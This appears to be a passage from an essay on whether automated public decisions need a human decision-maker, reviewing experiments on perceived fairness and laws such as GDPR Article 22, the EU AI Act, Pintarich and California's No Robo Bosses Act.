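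No available action could have prevented the final crash, yet participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. A designer could exploit this by offering an overseer a choice that makes no difference. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and say that oversight based on them should not satisfy legal requirements. Participants could always reject every action, but they rejected them all in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, probably because doing so would not have saved the drone.

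The restrictions also improved accuracy only when they left a single option, when the participant contributed almost nothing. The participants were not trained drone operators, and nothing real was at stake. The study measured only how responsible people felt and whom they held responsible, not whether anyone could fairly blame them.

### Bad design or a false principle?

A defender of the accountable-person condition can reply that all this evidence is about bad oversight. Many criminal defendants have overworked lawyers who hardly read their files, but few people conclude that defendants don't need lawyers. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly want researchers to look for better ways to combine people with AI, and don't think their results make combining them a bad idea.

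Some evidence suggests that human oversight can work better. A child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a program to score how much risk a reported child faced, and a fault made it display some wrong scores for a time. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule some recommendations. The staff had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form their own view. Green mentions this exception and also cites experiments in which people used a program's advice better if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing it.

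He still doubts that design can solve the whole problem, because judging a prediction can be harder than making one. He adds that even perfect oversight could make an unjust system harder to oppose. This is true of a program that carries out an unjust policy, but it is a reason to oppose the policy, and it would apply equally if officials did the work by hand.

Cost is a more serious difficulty for the case-by-case version. If an officer takes half an hour to form her own view before seeing the program's answer, the agency loses most of the savings that led it to buy the program. If the agency gives her only three minutes, it keeps the savings but can no longer say that she decided. The program could still help by selecting files or spotting missing documents, but an agency probably cannot have both real deliberation in every case and large savings in staff time.

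The defender's other reply is that an overseer may matter even if she doesn't improve accuracy, because the family needs somebody who can answer, and that this could be worth a few extra mistakes. However, an officer who approved a stop without reading the file can tell the family only that the program recommended it, which they could have read in the letter. A reviewer who opens the file when the family objects can give them her own judgement.

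### An overseer who can neither understand nor change a decision

The phrase "human in the loop" causes part of the confusion. Wilson and colleagues point out that a friend who keeps you in the loop is only giving you information, while an engineer's control loop carries instructions back to the machine. An officer who receives the nightly list of stopped payments is in the loop in the first sense, but she has no control over the decisions if she cannot understand the list or cancel any of the stops.

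Such an officer does not meet the case-by-case version, because she has decided nothing, or the review version, because she cannot restore a payment. She also cannot answer for the system, because she did not set its rules and cannot change them. The agency might still meet the institutional version if its leaders understand the program and can correct it, but that would be equally true without her. Her main effect may be that the family, and perhaps a newspaper, blame the wrong person.

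An officer who can cancel stops but doesn't know how the program chose them is in a better position. As an approver she could do little more than guess, but as a reviewer she may not need to understand the program, provided she can ignore its score, ask the family for evidence and decide the case afresh. The Dutch officials could have reviewed their files this way, but the program had already marked the families as suspect, and the rules allowed a case to be decided on a missing signature.

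## Do people accept decisions more readily when a person makes them?

An officer who signs decisions she does not understand may not improve them, but her signature may still reassure the families who receive them. If so, she increases acceptance, which a government might want even though it does not change the agency's right to decide. Researchers have measured acceptance in many experiments, often calling it "perceived legitimacy" or "perceived fairness".

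### Losing after a fair hearing

Much of this research builds on the work of the psychologist Tom Tyler. In 1984 he surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and the courts, and a year later he interviewed 804 of them again. Those who thought the authorities had treated them fairly were more willing to accept decisions and obey the law. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, summarise his work as showing that this held even for people whom a decision had left worse off. They cared about having a chance to speak, dealing with someone neutral and respectful, and getting an explanation they could follow.

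Suppose an officer listens to the mother's account of her brother's pension, reads the bank statements and politely refuses to restore the payments. Tyler's findings suggest that she would accept this more readily than the same refusal from an officer who ignored her. Surveys alone cannot prove that better treatment makes people more accepting, because people who already trust officials may also remember them as fairer. The second round of interviews helped address this problem because Tyler could account for what people had thought a year earlier.

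People seem to value being heard for its own sake, as well as for the chance to change the result. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students a work target. Some students could comment before the experimenters fixed the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change anything still rated it fairer than those who could not comment. Unfortunately, this also means that an agency could win some acceptance by inviting comments it intends to ignore.

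### A hearing before a robot judge

Tyler's respondents had dealt with human officials. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) ran two experiments to test whether people would consider a hearing before a machine as fair as one before a person. According to the American National Center for State Courts (NCSC, 2023), the scenarios included a refund for a damaged camera, bail before trial and a sentence for manslaughter, and the person whose case was heard lost each time.

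Participants generally thought the human judge was fairer. But the gap narrowed when the machine held a hearing and gave a decision people could understand, and in some circumstances participants rated the robot court as no less fair than the human one. The human judge's advantage had more to do with seeming accurate and thorough than with letting people speak or understanding their point of view. This fits poorly with the idea that the public shares the philosophical case for being judged by an equal. People who prefer human judges because they expect better decisions have a reason to change their minds if the machine improves.

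Three of the same researchers and two colleagues later studied mixed arrangements in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026). They asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but made the final decision. Overall, participants judged the mixed procedure to be as fair as the purely human one, even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. Involving a human completely closed the gap in perceived fairness between algorithmic and human decisions among White and conservative participants, but only partly closed it among others.

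This result is worrying because overseers often fail to catch errors. It suggests that an agency can win acceptance for its decisions by assigning an officer who hardly looks at the files. Green feared this when he argued that oversight policies make flawed programs seem safe.

An earlier experiment suggests people do notice how much the human contributes. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair governance with humans and machines*, compared four arrangements, ranging from full human discretion to full automation. Participants rated machine predictions with a lot of human involvement fairest and fully automated decisions least fair. Part of the difference came from how accurate they thought each arrangement was.

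### Who should divide the European budget?

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, studied a political choice that affects everyone, the European Union's budget. In April 2019 they showed 572 members of a German online panel the same pie chart of the budget. One group read that politicians had set the budget, another that an algorithm had, and a third that an algorithm had proposed it and politicians had then debated and passed it. Participants used scales from 1 to 5 to rate the arrangement they had read about.

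| What participants rated | Politicians | Algorithm | Both | Effect size (r), politicians against algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to take part | 1.90 | 1.45 | 1.66 | 0.25 |
| Fairness of the process | 2.92 | 2.55 | 2.84 | 0.15 |
| Likelihood of reaching the budget's goals | 3.37 | 3.18 | 3.31 | 0.11 |
| Acceptance of the decision | 3.15 | 2.67 | 3.12 | 0.15 |

Psychologists usually call an r of 0.1 small and 0.3 medium, so these differences are modest. Citizens' chance to take part was the only measure on which the mixed arrangement scored significantly worse than politicians alone, and no arrangement scored well on it.

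Everyone saw the same budget, so its contents cannot explain the differences. But participants also thought the algorithm's budget was less likely to achieve its goals, which suggests they judged its quality partly by who produced it.

Auditors checked the algorithm's budget, and the President of the European Commission and a commissioner received it for signature, but the panel still rated it below the budget that politicians had debated and could change. This fits poorly with the 2026 finding that minimal scrutiny is enough, though people may expect more debate over a continent's budget than over one defendant's bail. The panel was also better educated than the German population.

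### When the outcome matters more

Martin and Waldman studied decisions by companies, such as choosing songs for a playlist, hiring staff and paying insurance claims. They ran nine surveys, each of 384 to 538 Americans recruited through a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant read 20 to 30 short scenarios and used a slider running from −100 to +100 to show how far they agreed that "This decision is legitimate."

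Algorithmic decisions averaged 33 when the outcome was good for the person concerned and −4 when it was bad. As Tyler's work would predict, a chance to appeal to a review board helped considerably when the outcome was bad, raising the average to 18, but it made little difference when the outcome was good. A bad outcome with an appeal still scored lower than a good outcome without one. If the algorithm had partly relied on race, even a good outcome averaged −34, and an appeal raised that only to −25.

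Whether a person made the decision mattered much less than whether the outcome was good or bad. In two surveys with the same kinds of scenario, some of which involved race or another irrelevant factor, human decisions averaged −17 and algorithmic ones −21. Martin and Waldman do not test this difference, and different people answered the two surveys, but it is much smaller than the 37 points between good and bad outcomes. Telling people that the company had hired a professional to oversee the algorithm did no better than telling them a computer had decided, and in one survey it did about six points worse.

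Public decisions may be different. Waldman and Martin, in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, used the same method to ask about public policy and found that human oversight increased acceptance, especially for important decisions such as parole. Perhaps people expect a public authority, but not a music service, to employ someone who takes responsibility. For a benefits agency, the two studies together support a working appeal more strongly than an officer's signature, and they leave open how much the signature adds.

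### Has familiarity with AI changed the answer?

Starke and Lünich collected their data more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, when few participants could have discussed a personal problem with a machine. They cite a 2019 survey in which 25 percent of Europeans favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. Support already varied by country, from 19 percent in Portugal to 43 percent in the Netherlands.

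In the 2026 experiments on judges, people still thought machines less fair, so familiarity has not removed the gap. It is unclear whether the gap has shrunk, because the experiments did not use the same design as the earlier ones. Engel contrasts early research, which found a general aversion to algorithms, with newer work in which attitudes depend on the setting and on how the institution designs the procedure. He cites a 2026 article by Arian Henning and Pascal Langenbach on how giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer.

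*When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?* (Raviv, 2025) reports experiments within a national American survey in which people were more willing to accept algorithms when the purpose of the decision was to help. A benefits program may therefore meet less resistance if it uses an algorithm to find families who have not claimed benefits they are owed than if it uses one to stop payments.

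### Paying for a say over taxes

Political scientists use "input legitimacy" for acceptance that comes from taking part in a decision and "output legitimacy" for acceptance that comes from liking its results. Christoph Engel, Luigi Mittone and Azzurra Morreale tried to separate the two in a laboratory experiment, which Engel describes in his 2026 paper.

Participants, mostly students, earned a fixed sum by doing tedious work. They were supposed to pay 30 percent of it in tax to organisations on a list of ten. The researchers chose the list so that most participants would probably support some organisations but not others. By default, the recipient was random, but participants could give up a little of their income to vote on it instead. In one version the winner received all the tax, in another the three most popular organisations shared some of it, and in the third an organisation's share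 grew with its votes.

The more influence participants could have, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. The researchers also asked participants which organisations they thought would be popular, and most expected, correctly, that other people would also choose recipients they themselves found acceptable. Engel concludes that participants wanted a say mainly to direct the money where they wanted it to go, rather than for the sake of taking part.

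His reading is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out the alternative. More influence also meant more control over the money, so someone who valued having a say for its own sake would have paid for it too. A better test would offer people a vote after telling them it could not change the result. Some people might still want that vote, given that students felt better after commenting on a target that nobody would change.

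Proceduralists sometimes cite Tyler's work to support their side of the dispute between process and outcome. But an instrumentalist can explain Tyler's findings just as well if people like fair procedures mainly because they expect good results from them. That explanation implies that people will come to prefer software once they know it decides better. If they still want a human judge after seeing the evidence, they probably value something other than accuracy.

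But neither finding would settle the philosophical question, because whether a majority values participation only for its results or for its own sake, it could be mistaken about what gives a government the right to rule.

### Abiri on how to win acceptance

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that good performance will not be enough to make people accept automated power. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean acceptance. His main example is social media, which gave many more people a way to speak in public but left them asking why a few companies should set the rules. He proposes three principles for winning acceptance, none of which requires a person to make each decision.

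The principle of integration is that the rules should come from an institution people already regard as entitled to make them, such as a legislature or a public regulator. The benefits agency would publish its margin of tolerance in a regulation instead of leaving it in the supplier's settings. Abiri thinks private imitations of public institutions have limited value. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, issues reasoned rulings on what people may post. The board can make Meta's enforcement seem fairer, but it does not justify Meta having so much power over public speech.

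Familiarity requires that rules and reasons come in forms people already know how to use. Abiri draws on Sheila Jasanoff, who studied how countries differ in the way their publics test official claims. An agency might publish a short rulebook in plain language, keep its terms stable and announce changes in advance. But disclosing a mass of documents can confuse people, and disclosing evidence of failure can reduce trust if nobody has a plan to fix it.

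Contestation means that people can get a credible second look at a decision. They must know how to challenge it, and an impartial reviewer must have access to the evidence, meet a published deadline and be able to correct the result. Abiri adds that silence should not count as a refusal and that agencies should report which rules they changed because of appeals. This is close to the review version of the accountable-person condition, but Abiri argues for it because it will make people more likely to accept decisions.

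Martin and Waldman's results on appeals give contestation some experimental support. The case for the other two principles rests more on sociology and legal theory. Abiri relies heavily on Tyler, whose findings about human officials may not fully apply to software. Abiri warns that organisations can publish policies and set up review boards that change very little. He expects people to reject such procedures once they realise this, but the 2026 experiments on judges suggest that it may take them a while.

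### What acceptance can and cannot show

Acceptance has practical value whatever one thinks about the right to rule. Engel says that people comply with almost any law mainly because of how they feel officials or courts have treated them or those close to them. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) cites the political theorist David Beetham's argument that a government without acceptance needs much more force, which is expensive, and may collapse quickly if force fails. An instrumentalist should therefore count acceptance among a procedure's results. Families who trust the agency, for example, are more likely to send their payslips on time and report a change in income.

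Acceptance may also be evidence about what is right. Philosophers test their theories against considered judgements, the judgements people still hold after learning the facts and thinking about the objections. If most people continued to reject robot judges under those conditions, defenders of a theory that implies nothing is wrong with robot judges would need to explain that rejection. Ratings given on a slider in a few seconds are much weaker evidence. Participants who approved of a human who barely checked the algorithm may have thought that final authority matters even when nobody uses it, or may just have assumed that the human would catch serious mistakes. Researchers could find out by first telling participants how often overseers miss errors.

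But people can accept power that nobody has a right to use. Abiri reports research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that the outward forms of legality increased acceptance even of online censorship, although rights were not guaranteed and courts were not independent. People can also reject rightful decisions. In 1957 white crowds in Little Rock, Arkansas, tried to keep nine Black students out of a school that a federal court had ordered to admit them, but the court still had the authority to give that order.

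Treating acceptance as legitimacy would also give odd results when groups disagree. It would imply that the mixed court in the 2026 experiments would have a better right to judge people if more of the population were White and conservative. Surveys may also omit questions about the power itself, an omission that Stone and Mittelstadt criticise in research on fair algorithms. A participant who rates an insurer's refusal of a claim may take the insurer's power for granted.

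A feature in The Nation (2026) criticizes the promise that robot judges will let people "feel fairness and justice", because making people feel heard is different from hearing them. It also predicts that the feeling will not last once people face a real robot court. Experiments with imaginary cases cannot test that prediction, but the distinction between feeling heard and being heard holds even if the feeling lasts.

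Honesty about mistakes can reduce acceptance. Engel notes that transparency gives people more information but may also make occasional mistakes widely known. If the benefits agency published its error rate, some families might trust it less, although they would be better able to challenge its mistakes.

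## When does the law require a human decision-maker?

If the family asks a court to make the benefits agency assign an officer to its case, the judges will first check what that country's law requires. Some legal rules require a person to decide, while others let software decide as long as a person can reconsider the result or somebody controls the software.

### A letter that nobody meant to write

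Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An officer, Ian Celantano, talked to Pintarich, typed some details into a template and had a computer produce a letter, which he did not read before it went out. According to the letter, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by the end of January, a figure "inclusive of" interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. In May 2016 the office decided to cancel only a very small part of the interest.

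Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest and could not use it again. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three Federal Court of Australia judges held that it had never used the power. They reasoned that a decision to cancel interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had reached a conclusion about when Pintarich should pay, but not about the interest, and he wrongly believed that he had no authority to cancel so much. The two judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that the lump sum would settle the whole debt. They accepted that the outcome might seem unfair, but thought such mix-ups were unlikely to happen often.

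Justice Kerr dissented, writing that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" because government departments already use software to decide cases in bulk. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct was part of the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would see the result as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail that test, but Celantano had the authority to cancel the interest, his superiors had assigned him the request, and he had deliberately caused the letter to go out. In Kerr's view, officials should not be able to disown a letter because it does not match what they were thinking. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal, as The Tax Institute (2018) reported.

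The majority's reasoning is the clearest legal expression of the case-by-case version of the accountable-person condition, since it implies that a matter has not been decided unless someone has thought about it. But because the majority required human thought, the agency was not bound by its own letter, and the person who had relied on the letter lost. The family could use the same reasoning to argue that nobody had decided to stop its payments, but the agency could also use it against a family whose payments the software had restored by mistake. Kerr's approach is better at making an agency answer for what it sends out.

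The ruling is also narrow. It concerned one power in one tax statute, and both sides had assumed that using the power required a decision. The judges did not rule out parliament letting software decide.

### Discretion as the dividing line

German law comes close to the case-by-case version for some decisions but not for others. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since January 2017, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). Discretion means that officials may choose what to do once the legal conditions are met. A margin of judgement means that they have some leeway in deciding whether a vague condition, such as a candidate's suitability for a post, is met.

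The first condition leaves the choice to automate with lawmakers, which fits the German idea of an unbroken chain from voters to officials. The second keeps the weighing of individual circumstances for people. Broadcasters may automate notices about the broadcasting fee, according to Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*. These notices need very little weighing because nearly every household owes the same amount.

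Welfare falls under a looser rule. Guckelberger (2024) explains in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that German tax and social law allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case, and that the authorities choose whether to automate. Under the social code, they must also consider relevant facts that a claimant supplies and the automatic procedure would not have found. A German agency would therefore have to consider the mother's statement that the pension in her account belongs to her brother, provided she has a way to submit it.

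New Zealand's parliament made a similar distinction in May 2026, in a law widening the use of automated decisions in welfare. The minister, Louise Upston, said in the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) that software would take over straightforward decisions that "do not require discretion", giving case managers more time with clients. She defended the law mainly on grounds of efficiency and consistency, so two countries can make nearly the same distinction for different reasons.

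Where the law requires a human to make discretionary decisions, a legislature can avoid the requirement by replacing discretion with a fixed rule. Suppose officers may waive a debt if repayment would cause "serious hardship". If the legislature replaces that test with a savings limit, no discretion remains and software may decide. The new rule may be more consistent, but a family with savings just above the limit can no longer ask anyone to consider its circumstances.

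### Writing down discretion in advance

Australia's 2026 law on its National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for people with disabilities, goes further than the German rule by letting software make some decisions that involve discretion. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the scheme's chief executive first publishes an instrument that lists particular circumstances and the outcome that always follows from each. A computer must be able to establish those circumstances objectively, and the chief executive must be satisfied that the list reflects how he or she would decide. For example, software might approve a claim for equipment if the item is cheap, appears on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan. Any case that doesn't match the instrument's list goes to a human decision-maker.

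The chief executive must authorise the software in writing and cannot delegate that task. The law treats whatever the software does as the chief executive's own act "for all purposes", so nobody has to look for a mental process, as the judges did in Pintarich's case. Like the Carltona principle, this determines who legally counts as the decision-maker. But the chief executive must also have approved the rule the software applies, and may replace a result that is not "correct or preferable". This is a demanding form of the system version, in which a named person deliberates about kinds of case beforehand and is accountable for all of them.

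Santow and Sacher (2026) call it "baffling" that, after Robodebt, the bill would allow automated decisions in such a sensitive area with so few safeguards. Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, also warned that automated decisions would be harder to review, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The department says in its memorandum that the bill leaves existing rights to a review of the merits unchanged. Both could be right, because a person may keep the right to a review and still find it harder to challenge a checklist than an officer's reasons. Where there was no right to a review before, the bill would not create one, so the person could only complain and hope that the chief executive steps in.

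A dispute over Australian aged care shows what can happen when the law requires a person to take part in a decision but gives them no power to change it. Since November 2025, human assessors have had to enter what they learn about an older person into a tool that determines the level of funding. They could not override the tool, even when it assigned less support to someone whose health had worsened. iTnews reports that the department received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate has passed a bill to make the tool support assessors' judgement instead of replacing it, but the lower house had not yet agreed when iTnews published its report.

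### Article 22 and the score that decides

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, is the best-known legal protection against automated decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as stopping a family's benefits clearly does.

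An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 22 therefore follows the case-by-case version by default, but usually the review version where an exception applies.

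The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) partly closed a loophole in Article 22 in its first ruling on the article, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the article by having somebody press a button at the end. In this case, a bank had refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When OQ asked for details, SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weight of each factor secret. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision.

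The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The bank refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was low. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court as saying there would be "a risk of circumventing" Article 22 and a gap in legal protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant could then demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

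According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people are protected even if they never invoke it. The National Law Review notes that the court left the German judges to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

The court reasoned practically, looking past the formal decision to what had determined the outcome and who could explain it. The same approach would be a problem for an agency whose officer signs 3,000 stops a month, because she too draws strongly on the program's output. But the ruling concerned two separate companies, and it does not settle how much an officer must do before her own agency's decision no longer counts as "solely" automated.

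### What the person who objects must be told

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know how it was made. In a case the CJEU decided in February 2025, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When the customer asked how the check worked, Dun & Bradstreet invoked trade secrecy.

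The CJEU held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs her interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

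The court reasoned, much as Vredenburgh does, that people need an explanation to use their right to express a view and contest the decision. Pamuk's objection to counterfactual explanations also applies to the remedy. The family could learn from such an explanation that it would have kept its payments without the pension, but not why the agency counts other people's money.

### Britain changes the default

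After leaving the European Union, the United Kingdom kept Article 22 in its own law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now generally let software alone make significant decisions, but strict limits remain when a decision relies on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. Organisations must tell the people affected about these decisions and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

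This is almost entirely the review version. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which should prevent an agency from avoiding the safeguards by having an officer sign its decisions. To avoid offering reviews, an agency has to show that its officers do more than sign. The government presented the change as a way to make useful automation easier while still protecting people.

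The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025. The proposal would reword Article 22 to list when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of beginning with a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that a company may rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the proposal before it can become law. The three exceptions would stay, so the practical effect might be modest, but presenting them as permissions rather than as exceptions to a right would weaken the suggestion that people are normally owed a human decision.

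### Dismissal by software in California

California moved in the other direction with a bill known as the No Robo Bosses Act, and Governor Gavin Newsom's signing of it became public on 30 September 2026. From July 2027, employers there may not discipline or dismiss a worker based on software alone. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, an employer that relies "primarily" on a program's output must have a person corroborate it using the underlying information or other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. If the person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it. The worker must receive written notice that software was the main basis for the decision and may ask for a description of the data the software used.

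This requires a person to be involved before every such dismissal, so it is closer to the case-by-case version than the European rules are. The person must also do much more than sign. But checking an output is not quite the same as making a decision. Suppose a warehouse program recommends dismissing a man who was late 12 times. A manager could confirm all 12 dates without asking whether he was caring for a sick child, or whether lateness justifies dismissal. The worker gets the name of someone to contact for more information, but that is not a right to have anyone reconsider the dismissal.

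Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, said in the California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* that the bill was meant to prevent abuses. Newsom's statement in *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) was about people having "a voice in the decisions shaping their future", which sounds more like a claim about who should decide. Yet in 2025 he had vetoed a broader bill that also covered hiring, promotion and the assignment of work. If workers have a moral claim to a human decision, it is hard to see why that claim would protect people from being fired by software but not from being refused a job by it.

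### Overseers under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

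Neither article generally requires the overseer to make each decision. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Two people must usually verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 14 also does not give the family a right to speak to the overseer, though another article entitles people to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

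The stated aim of Article 14 is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The rule therefore treats human oversight as a means to that end, so the evidence that overseers often miss errors counts directly against relying on it.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The Act defines AI systems by their ability to infer how to produce outputs, so even after those dates it probably won't cover the agency's simplest program, which only compares income with a limit using rules people wrote. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to that program, because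 it does not depend on how sophisticated the software is.

### The French limit on programs that rewrite their rules

In 2018 the French parliament widened the power of public bodies to make individual decisions by algorithm alone. More than 60 senators challenged the law's constitutionality before the Constitutional Council. They argued that officials who used self-learning programs would be giving up their power to make rules.

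The Council upheld the law that June because officials would still define the rules and criteria in advance, but it relied on several conditions. The authority must tell people that it used an algorithm and explain it on request. If it cannot explain the algorithm's main principles without revealing a protected secret, it may not base a decision on the algorithm alone. A person who appeals to the authority must get an answer that does not rest solely on the algorithm.

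The official in charge must also master the program, including any changes to it, well enough to explain in detail and in plain terms how it was applied to the person concerned. The Council therefore concluded that an algorithm able to revise its own rules cannot be the only basis for an individual decision unless that official controls and validates the revisions.

The Council allowed machine learning and did not require an official to study every case. The agency could train a program on old files, test what it had learned, approve it and leave it unchanged until the next approval, but it could not let the program adjust its own margin every night. It is harder to say whether anyone has "mastery" of a large neural network that stays the same but that nobody can interpret. Many such networks would fail if explaining in detail means describing how the program reached its result, but more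 could pass if it means stating the purpose, the data and what would have changed the outcome.

### Coglianese and Lehr on American law

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22. In *Regulating by Robot*, Cary Coglianese and David Lehr (2017) consider the main legal objections and argue that existing doctrine gives federal agencies broad freedom to use machine learning, even for decisions that people now make.

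One objection to delegating decisions to a program is that Congress may not hand over its powers without an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives them. Coglianese and Lehr reply that a learning program needs a precisely stated goal, which officials have to write. Courts have also been suspicious of delegation to private companies because companies have their own interests, which programs lack. A second objection comes from due process, but an accurate, cheap program may do well on the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the disability benefits case. A third is that agencies must give reasons for their actions. Coglianese and Lehr think an agency can usually meet this duty by explaining the program's goal, the data it used and how the agency checked the results, without explaining each prediction.

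On their account, officials answer for the software by choosing its goal, testing it and defending it in court, which is the system version again. Their first reply is less convincing today than the others, because an official who sets up a language model may give it instructions as vague as "be fair to claimants", and much of its behaviour comes from the supplier's training.

American judges have been stricter about secrecy than about automation. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant complained that he could not examine how COMPAS had calculated his risk. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consider the score as long as it was not the determining factor and came with written warnings about its limits. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas allowed Houston's teachers to take their school district to trial over ratings from a private company's secret formula, because teachers who could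 lose their jobs had no way to check the scores. The district would have had a much better defence if it had published a formula teachers could verify, even if no person had rated anyone.

### From what the law requires to what is right

Many of these rules let a person who objects reach a human with the power to change the result. Lawmakers settled on this while dealing with real cases and budgets, so their agreement is better evidence of considered judgement than a rating on a slider. It is much weaker evidence for requiring a human decision in each case, a requirement that mostly remains where there is discretion or where somebody may lose a job.

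The agreement also exists largely because one idea spread between countries, rather than because several countries discovered the same moral truth independently. A French law of 1978 forbade courts to base judgements of human conduct on automated profiles, and forbade other decisions based on such profiles alone. The European Community adopted a similar rule in 1995, the GDPR replaced that rule with Article 22, and Britain inherited Article 22 and later loosened it.

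Lawmakers also disagree about why a person should be involved. The CJEU wanted to close a gap in protection, the drafters of the AI Act wanted to reduce risk, and New Zealand's minister wanted to free up staff. An instrumentalist could support all of these aims and repeal the rules as soon as something else served them better. Only the majority in *Pintarich* relied on an idea of what a decision is, and they were interpreting a tax statute. Britain's change of default in 2026 altered what British agencies may lawfully do, but it can hardly have altered their moral obligations.

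Law directly affects legitimacy when a statute requires an official to decide. An agency that lets software decide instead exceeds the power parliament gave it, and people of almost any philosophical view can object to that. A German family could make this objection if software decided a matter the law had left to an official's discretion. A family in a country without such a statute would need a moral argument that its parliament ought to pass one.
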